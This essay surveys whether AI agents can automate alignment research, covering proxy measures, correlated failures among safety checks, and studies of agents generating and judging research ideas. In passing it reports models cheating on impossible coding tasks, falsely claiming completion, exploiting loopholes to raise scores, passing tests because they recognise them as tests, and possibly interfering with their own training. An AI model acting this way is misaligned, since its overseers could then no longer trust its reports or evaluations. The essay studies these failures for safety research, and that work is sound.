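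Researchers who want a more capable model can measure something close to what they want, change the training and measure again. Alignment researchers want to know whether a model will do serious harm when it has the chance, but they cannot give it the chance to find out. They therefore study proxies, such as honesty tests, signals inside the network, and weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave. Then they have to judge how much a result implies about the model they are worried about. Bowkis and colleagues consider this judgement one of the most important tasks that are hard to supervise, along with combining many such results into one estimate.

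If people are bad at judging whether solving the stated problem solves the intended one, agents trained on human approval will learn the same flaws. The training removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. And agents can produce far more research than people can read carefully.

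Bowkis and colleagues point to warning signs in models from spring 2026. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that people can still catch most errors of this kind fairly easily, so the figures show that agents produce misleading work but not that it escapes review.

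The argument gives good reason to think this failure is possible, but no estimate of how likely it is. Carlsmith is more optimistic about the large part of the field that resembles normal science, because people have a fairly good record of evaluating such work. The two positions are partly compatible, because a reviewer might correctly judge that an experiment was sound and its conclusions about a small model were true, and still be wrong about what it implies for a much more capable one.

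### Five checks and one shared flaw

Combining results is difficult because they may all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose five checks look for a dangerous fault, and each misses it 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss it is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001

or one in 100,000. Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that all five depend on the same false assumption, in which case none of them can detect the fault. The chance that they all miss it becomes

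0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.05

or about one in 20. Adding five more checks of the same kind would hardly change this figure, although it would make the evidence look much more impressive.

Suppose that one model in five has the fault and that the checks never raise a false alarm. If the checks are independent, a model that passes all five has about a 1 in 400,000 chance of having the fault. With the possible shared flaw, the chance is about 1 in 80. A developer might reasonably release a model in the first case but not in the second.

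The five results are identical in both cases, so nobody can use them to tell which figure is right. That depends almost entirely on the 5% chance of a shared flaw, which somebody has to estimate. If the true chance is 1%, all five checks miss the fault about once in 100 cases instead of once in 20. Researchers can get some evidence by planting faults in test models and counting how often all the checks miss them, but real faults may be harder to find than the ones they thought to plant.

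Bowkis and colleagues give a similar example in which ten papers each offer evidence that a new model is not scheming. If all ten rely on the same theory of how models come to adopt a character, and that theory is wrong, the evidence in all of them may be unsound. This is more likely when the researchers are agents with the same weights and training data, although human researchers also share biases and methods.

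Looking for links between pairs of studies can miss some problems. For example, two unknown facts about a model might each be as likely true as false, and independent of each other. Check A misses a fault if the first fact is true, check B misses it if the second is true, and check C misses it if both are true or both are false. Each check then misses the fault half the time, and knowing the result of one doesn't help predict the result of another. If the three checks were fully independent, they would all miss the fault one time in eight. They actually all miss it one time in four, because this happens whenever both facts are true.

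### Judgement after the results

Analysing results normally counts as execution, and much of it clearly is, but some of it is problem formulation. Checking whether a method raised a score, or whether the difference could be due to chance, doesn't require knowing why anyone chose that score. But to work out what the score implies about the original worry, researchers have to ask again whether it is a good proxy, as they did when they wrote the task statement. They may now be able to answer better, because they have seen how solvers satisfied the task statement.

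The December 2025 experiment shows that confirming that an answer solves the intended problem can be a large part of the human work. Feng and colleagues' longest and hardest step was the last one, checking whether each correct answer addressed the intended problem and whether anyone had already published it. The number of successes fell during this step and again after outside experts saw the results. Most of the late changes came from finding earlier solutions, so not all of this time went into working out what Erdős meant.

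Measuring formulation only until the task statement is ready therefore understates its share of the work. In the earlier example, fifty teams share a problem statement that took ten weeks to produce, and each spends two weeks on an attempt, so formulation is 9% of the total. If someone also spends one working day judging what each attempt implies, that adds ten weeks of formulation, bringing it to 20 weeks out of 120, or 17%. If agents make the attempts, people spend half their time stating the problem and half judging the answers. Each further attempt adds to the judging time but not to the time spent stating the problem.

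How much judgement it takes to tell whether solving the stated problem solves the intended one depends on the statement. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov, nobody had to ask whether checkmate was a good proxy for winning at chess, because checkmate wins the game by definition.

### Looking where the light is

People may also choose problems by how easy they are to state and score. Wentworth's essay *The Field of AI Alignment* begins with a joke about a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but is looking for them under a streetlight, because that is where the light is. Wentworth thinks most alignment researchers do much the same, working on problems that are easy to make progress on instead of the ones likely to decide whether humanity survives.

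His main explanation holds even if no one chooses badly. Imagine two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows about the diamond in the vault. She comes to understand why it is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and leaves to work on governance. Bob spends the same months on debate between AI systems and gets small but tangible results. He stays, and funders keep paying him because they can see his progress but can hardly measure how much it matters.

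To illustrate how strong this effect could be, suppose 50 researchers start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones. Each year, half of those still working on hard problems give up, compared with a tenth of those on easy ones. After three years, about 6 people are still working on hard problems and 36 on easy ones. About 85% of the remaining researchers then work on easy problems, even though no one decided that those were more important.

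Wentworth adds a psychological explanation. A third newcomer, Carol, realises that a clever enough AI could tamter with every sensor, and briefly wonders whether the problem could be solved without sensors. She sees no way to begin, and within seconds she is thinking about an easier problem. She might later justify this by saying that the easier version is a useful step, or that it will help with near-term systems, which can then solve the rest. Wentworth thinks people with roughly the technical skill of a postdoctoral physicist are more likely to see how to begin, and proposes recruiting them into a community largely separate from the present field.

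The selection effect is plausible, and it would apply in any field where progress is easier to see than importance. In the essay, Wentworth assumes that the popular problems are the wrong ones and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments, though he accepts that the easy problems could in principle be the right ones to work on. His explanation of Carol's behaviour is also hard to test, because any reason a researcher gives for choosing an easier problem can count as a rationalisation, even though the reason is sometimes good. Solving a simpler version first is a normal way to make progress on a hard problem, and it is how Garrabrant and colleagues reached logical induction.

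AI agents could strengthen the drift, since they make scored problems much easier to work on but help little with the others. Wen and colleagues hope instead that agents will take over the scored problems and free people to work on the rest. The outcome will depend partly on whether funders and employers reward people for months of work that may produce nothing measurable.

### What better tests can fix

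One response to these worries is to hide some tests from the solver. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) applies this idea strictly in a benchmark of 68 open problems. The agent works in a sealed environment, and a checker in a separate environment verifies its proof. The checker requires the theorem and every definition it depends on to match a trusted copy exactly, so an agent cannot pass by changing the problem. With a budget of up to $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and four other models solved none.

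This protects the statement from the solver, but the automatic checking still relies on someone who knows the subject well to get the statement right. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), Bloom had already done a crucial part of this on the website, where he worked out the most sensible version of questions that Erdős had put unclearly. Some of the problems he chose for the benchmark could still be read as several different questions, and he picked the one that best captured the "spirit", which was usually the hardest. He also reviewed the statements that a machine had translated into Lean.

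Withheld tests do the same job in alignment. They can reveal that a method works only on the questions it was tuned on, as they did in the 2026 experiments when gains on one benchmark failed to carry over to others. But a withheld test won't reveal a mistake it shares with the earlier tests. For example, if a model recognises every test as a test and behaves well for that reason, it will pass the withheld test too.

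Using several measures at once has a similar limit. It helps a great deal if the measures fail for different reasons, but very little otherwise. Researchers who want protection from the 5% in the example therefore need checks with different assumptions more than they need additional checks. For example, they could combine a test of behaviour with an examination of the network's internal activity.

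A reviewer could also reduce the number of results to combine. Bowkis and colleagues consider having an agent select the few most important papers, but people would then have to decide whether to trust the selection, which is also difficult. They also suggest having an agent carry out a few new studies that capture what a large body of research has found. Another agent would then try to predict the original papers' conclusions from the new studies alone, and its accuracy would be used to score them. Because there would be only a few new studies, people could read them much more carefully than the originals. But if the original papers share a false assumption, new studies that predict their conclusions well may rest on it too.

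### Where people can afford to be wrong

Mathematicians deal with faulty statements mainly by correcting them after someone exposes the fault. The people who maintain *Formal Conjectures* regularly run automated provers on the whole collection. When a prover succeeds on an open problem, they inspect the result and most often find an error in the statement. After an AI system solved another Erdős problem, number 728, Tao noted that the problem's original wording also allowed some unwanted trivial solutions. A solver that exploits loopholes is useful in this setting because people can close each loophole it finds.

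This works because people can see the failure and it does no terrible harm. A mis-stated conjecture wastes some time and perhaps leads to an embarrassing announcement. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Griffin (2026) describes a trade-off between how direct feedback is and how safe it is. A medical researcher can test a drug on cells in a dish, which is safe but may reveal little about its effect on patients, or give it to patients, who may die if it doesn't work. Someone training an AI to make money can start with a pretend trading account, move on to a real one, and finally let it try to increase the value of a company. Each step gives more direct feedback and carries more risk, but even at the last step a company could usually survive a mistake and learn from it. Griffin argues that alignment may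 have no such sequence of steps, since nobody can release a dangerous superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and then adjust the training.

That is true of the worst cases, but alignment researchers have safe feedback on many others. If a chatbot flatters its users too much, people notice, and the developer can retrain it. Researchers can also make a small model deceptive on purpose and see whether their methods detect the deception. Safe feedback is missing when a model can hide the failure, or when the first failure does irreparable harm. Researchers can use withheld tests and multiple measures without waiting for a real failure. But to find out whether these predict one, they would have to compare the results with how models later behave in use, which they can't do safely for the most dangerous behaviour.

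How serious this gap is depends partly on how much each new model differs from the last. One reader replied to Griffin that AI progress has been rapid but continuous, and that the differences between successive models are getting smaller because companies release them more often. If so, lessons from one model's failures should mostly apply to the next. The plan to have each generation of agents help align its successor relies on the same idea. But a small increase in general ability could bring an important change in behaviour. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to interfere with its own training. Every earlier study that assumed this could not happen would become unreliable at once.

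The same reader pointed out that people also find it hard to do alignment research without a measurable goal. Bowkis and colleagues agree that human research contains undetected errors, but argue that agents' errors will be harder to find. If people would otherwise do the research themselves, the relevant question is whether agents would do it worse. That comparison is less relevant to someone deciding whether to release a model, because an assessment that matches the best people could produce may still not be good enough.

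Researchers can test part of this safely by using problems whose answers someone already knows. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving agents the notes and code from research projects finished after the agents' training cutoff, then comparing how well the agents continue the work with how well the original researchers did. They also suggest testing whether a given supervision method helps non-experts correctly answer questions that only experts can judge.

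## Whether AI can formulate the problems too

If AI agents could find and state the right questions themselves, formulation would not slow automation, however large its share of the work. In early 2026, the evaluation group METR assessed the risks from agents inside four leading AI companies and found no evidence that any of the companies relied on agents to set research agendas (reported in *rTaste*, Kanke 2026). But the companies may have delegated less to agents than agents can do.

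Formulating a problem takes at least three abilities: producing candidate formulations, choosing among them, and noticing when the chosen one misses the original concern. An AI could have one of these without the others. In weak-to-strong supervision, for example, someone had to think of using a small model in place of the human supervisor, prefer that to other ways of studying the problem, and see that a small model's mistakes may differ in kind from a person's.

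### Research that people can only think about

Developers need some way to grade what they train an AI to do, so training one to formulate problems depends heavily on whether people can tell good formulations from bad ones. Carlsmith's 2025 distinction between conceptual research and empirical work that resembles normal science matters here. Einstein's theory of relativity took great conceptual insight, but it is not conceptual research in this sense because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions. Carlsmith's examples of conceptual research include the original work on eliciting latent knowledge and on logical induction. Mathematicians can check the proofs about logical induction, but no proof can show that its criterion was the right one to aim for.

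People often disagree on such questions, as they do in philosophy and politics. Empirical alignment researchers, by contrast, can look inside a model, change it and repeat an experiment at computer speed, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain. Carlsmith's worry about automating conceptual research is mostly about evaluating the results, since he already found the models of 2025 better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates.

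Automating empirical research could still help with conceptual research, because people can run experiments to test methods of supervising AI. Carlsmith suggests keeping recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then seeing whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reach the same results. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether a supervision method helps people find them. AI agents could run many such experiments and think of new ones. People would then use the methods that worked best to supervise research they cannot otherwise check.

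The last step is the least certain, because real mistakes may again be harder to find than planted ones, and Carlsmith accepts that nobody knows how far these methods will go. But Carlsmith doubts that people need major conceptual advances to build an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts, just as they may not need to do much physics to build an AI that does physics.

Formulation belongs partly to each category. At first, researchers can only argue about whether a benchmark measures deception. Once agents have worked on it, researchers can check whether the gains carry over to other benchmarks and reject some bad formulations without settling what deception is.

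### Garbage in, garbage out

*Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to* describes a "garbage-in, garbage-out" worry, which it credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Wentworth. Developers want AI to do alignment research because they do not know how to do it themselves. If they train the AI by grading its research, they will tend to reward work that agrees with their own mistaken views, and the AI will learn to repeat those views.

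The post suggests grading how agents reach their conclusions. Graders would check, for example, whether an agent changes its beliefs in response to evidence and identifies the important uncertainties. They would use questions they have no strong opinions about, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment, so that they are less tempted to reward agents for agreeing with them. Developers could check whether this works by leaving everything after 2020 out of the training data and seeing whether the agents rediscover important later findings.

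A similar check might work for formulation. Researchers could train a model only on text from before 2006, ask it to define privacy, and compare its definitions with the one Dwork and colleagues published that year. This would be expensive because each test needs its own specially trained model.

The proposal depends on agents that start out reasonably honest and stay honest as their research gets harder. An agent that had learned to make its reasoning look good could earn the same grades on easy questions as an honest one. One reader added that the worrying kind of bad research is so hard to tell from good research that finding its mistakes can take longer than doing the work from scratch. The post's author replied that people also have messy goals and make subtle mistakes, yet would probably solve the problem given enough time.

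Part of the disagreement is about how much of the work is formulation. One participant guessed that AI systems able to do week-long machine-learning tasks, but without interesting ideas of their own, could speed up safety research 5 to 10 times. By the speed-up formula, this is possible only if the work these systems can't do takes at most 10 to 20% of the time. Another participant doubted that such tasks make up over 90% of the path to a deep understanding of intelligence. The first didn't think people needed this understanding to improve their chances, so the two also disagreed about what the research has to achieve.

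### Plenty of candidates

Models have been able to produce plausible research ideas for some time. In 2024, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto at Stanford compared proposals by human researchers with proposals by Claude 3.5 Sonnet on seven topics, including safety and factuality. Each proposal contained a problem statement, a motivation and a step-by-step plan. Experts who did not know who had written each proposal rated the model's ideas as more novel. But the advantage disappeared when researchers carried out ideas from the study in work published in 2025. *When LLMs Propose Research Ideas*, a summary of the 2024 study, adds that the model judged proposals less convincingly than it wrote them.

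Kanke tested much newer models in October 2026. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, read seven recent papers about language models. For each paper, each model proposed five small experiments, once working alone and once as a team of copies. Other agents then ran the experiments, and a panel of three models judged 194 of the 415 to be sound, valuable and new. A set of five cost $15 to $24 on average, including the cost of running them.

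Most of these experiments stayed close to the paper. Two thirds built on it, a quarter checked one of its claims and only 5% opened a new direction. To see how obvious the ideas were, Kanke had each model list ten follow-up experiments after reading only the paper, and 44% of the experiments matched something on those lists. The models differed a good deal, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol produced two thirds of the non-obvious experiments that went beyond the paper. Models made all of these judgements. Kanke did not give human researchers the same task, so we do not know whether they would have been more original.

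The agents also had to write a small part of each experiment's task statement by choosing a statistic and the threshold it had to pass. These tests were often poor guides to what an experiment had shown. The reviewing models found the evidence inconclusive in 20% of the sound experiments that passed their own test. For one paper, four sets of proposals contained much the same experiment, and all four results supported the hypothesis. Three set the threshold at a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth set it at 8 points and failed.

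A larger study, *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), had agents write more than 90,000 proposals from the literature of four areas of AI research up to the end of 2025, then compared them with papers that people published in 2026. Even human papers seldom share the same idea, so the study used the overlap among the 2026 papers as its standard. On average, the agents' proposals overlapped with those papers only 18% as much as the papers overlapped with one another.

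The proposals matched human papers much more often on the problem than on the approach or research plan. This is partly because problems are less specific, and human papers show the same pattern. Zhong and colleagues still conclude that the agents' main weakness is deciding how to pursue a problem, rather than choosing what to work on. However, a "problem" in their comparison can be as broad as the delay caused by loading parts of a large model into memory, which is closer to a research direction than to a task statement. Turning it into a task requires deciding what to measure and what would count as success. These decisions belong partly to the research plan, where the proposals almost never matched human papers.

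Matching human papers is also a poor measure of quality. Llama 4 Scout matched more human ideas than any of the other five models, yet its proposals received the lowest ratings from expert reviewers. The reviewers rated the agents' proposals 11 points lower than the human papers on a 100-point scale, without knowing which documents came from AI. The gap in expected success was 20 points, and it grew to 26 for proposals that resembled no human paper, which suggests that the agents were not finding good directions that people had overlooked. But the comparison favours people, since researchers often drop ideas that fail and publish the ones that work. Zhong and colleagues also did not test the strongest models, so their results are better evidence about cheaper ones, such as Claude Haiku 4.5.

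### Choosing among them

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can choose between research proposals in AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, such as what research would help when defences against prompt injection do well on benchmarks but new attacks still succeed in practice. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test used 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher felt confident and had scored one at least two points higher than the other.

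Other researchers favoured the same proposal in their scores 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 did so 60% of the time, and the other models did about as well as random guessing. Several of those models were among the strongest available on other tasks, so general ability did not reliably come with good judgement of research.

The human standard is weak. Baig and colleagues found that researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussing the proposals, hardly more than chance. Agreement reached 68% after discussion, and only when the researchers felt confident. The models, which had no discussion, did worse than researchers who had talked the proposals over, but not necessarily worse than a researcher working alone. The researchers also had only about ten minutes for each proposal, including the discussion. With 92 pairs, each model's score could easily be off by ten percentage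 points.

Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got most of the remaining 18 wrong. This bears directly on formulation because both proposals in each of those 18 pairs answered the same question, so the model was choosing between two ways of studying one concern. Eighteen pairs are too few to prove much, and the errors have a fairly simple explanation. Models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question, although they were instructed not to. Their accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 percentage points when Baig and colleagues removed the question.

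Agents are not clearly better at choosing among their own ideas. Kanke's agents ranked their five experiments before anyone ran them, and their first choice matched the judges' favourite in 38% of cases. A random pick would have matched it 20% of the time, but Kanke found no evidence that the ranking was better than taking the experiment the agent had written first. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the more basic skill of judging whether a proposal is sound, using 1,099 machine-learning proposals that conference reviewers had already scored for soundness. According to Kanke, the models were strongly biased towards approving the proposals.

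Developers can probably train models to choose ideas better where they have a record of which ideas worked. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained a small model to predict which of two ideas would score higher, using 11,488 pairs with known winners from public leaderboards. By comparison, the 92 pairs in *TASTE* took about 90 hours of researchers' time. Leaderboards show only which method did better on a benchmark, so they provide little evidence about whether anyone should have used that benchmark.

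### Diversity instead of taste

AI may not always need to choose well. Wen and colleagues write that, if taste only means picking directions that lead to good results, it is "debatable whether we need taste or just diversity". In their experiment, agents could try many different methods and let the score decide between them. Suppose 50 methods each have a 5% chance of working, independently of one another. The chance that at least one works is

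1 − 0.95^50 = 0.92

or 92%, and the score will show which one it is.

This is a good argument about methods, but it doesn't carry over easily to formulations. There is usually no score for how well a metric captures a concern, so someone has to compare the candidates. In a knockout tournament with 16 formulations, the best one has to win four comparisons. If the judge picks the better formulation 60% of the time, the best one wins with probability 0.6^4, or 13%. This rises to 35% if the judge is right 77% of the time, compared with 6% for coin tosses. Real judges would probably do worse, because the 60% and 77% figures come from pairs in which one proposal was clearly better.

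Africa's forecast of a twofold gain without a step change was about formulations, so it doesn't conflict with what Wen and colleagues say about methods. The forecast is a guess from experience, but it fits the 2026 results fairly well, since models can supply many candidates but are much weaker at choosing among them.

Africa also describes two developments that could make the forecast wrong. Someone might build tools that quickly turn a formalisation into testable predictions, so that experiments could rule out bad formalisations. Or taste might come mostly from general reasoning and search, in which case it could improve suddenly as models get better at those. The *TASTE* results slightly support the second possibility, because Fable 5 scored 48% with brief reasoning and 60% with longer reasoning. No other model improved consistently with longer reasoning.

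### Noticing that something is wrong

Even a good researcher often starts with a poor formulation and needs to notice this and change course. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for computing. The researchers who wrote the papers also wrote the questions and later graded the results. One question was about the personas of language models, Africa's example of a concept with several possible definitions, and Africa was one of the graders.

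The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, needed almost no help with the engineering. They also came up with hypotheses similar to the authors' own. But they tested these on small datasets they had invented or picked by hand, and quickly rejected the most ambitious hypotheses. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The graders gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

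The agents could also have their drafts reviewed by a separate AI that saw only the paper. In about fifteen rounds, the reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that the human graders later found. For example, it asked how a fixed list of words could measure verbosity rather than topic, a doubt that should lead a researcher to reconsider the measure. The agents mostly responded to the reviews by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. In contrast, Højmark and colleagues replaced their first measure of reward-seeking when it failed on models whose preferences they knew.

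According to Kirgis and colleagues, the agents had trouble telling which criticisms mattered most, because the reviews listed serious faults among many minor ones. The reviewers may have understood less than they seemed to, since a reviewer that rejected every paper would also have been right about these two.

These are only two papers. The graders knew an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. GPT-5.6 Sol made similar mistakes on one of the questions, but stronger models have appeared since. People chose the questions, so the study is more direct evidence about whether agents notice a bad approach than about whether they notice a bad question.

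*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) cites this study as evidence of a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Kapoor and Narayanan also worked on the study. The study is good evidence of a large gap in the summer of 2026, because agents were failing at these papers while doing very well on alignment problems with automatic scores. It is weaker evidence that the gap is growing, because a single round of tests cannot show a trend. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests regularly with newer models. Even if the gap is growing, AI may still be getting better at open-ended research, only more slowly.

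Agents can be very good at finding faults in a task statement when the faults help them score higher, as their shortcuts in the weak-to-strong experiment showed. People could reward agents for reporting such faults before anyone relies on the score. This would probably catch many loopholes, because a person can usually recognise a shortcut once an agent has demonstrated it. It would help much less with doubts such as whether a small model makes the same kinds of mistakes as a human supervisor, because an agent could not demonstrate a mismatch by raising its score.
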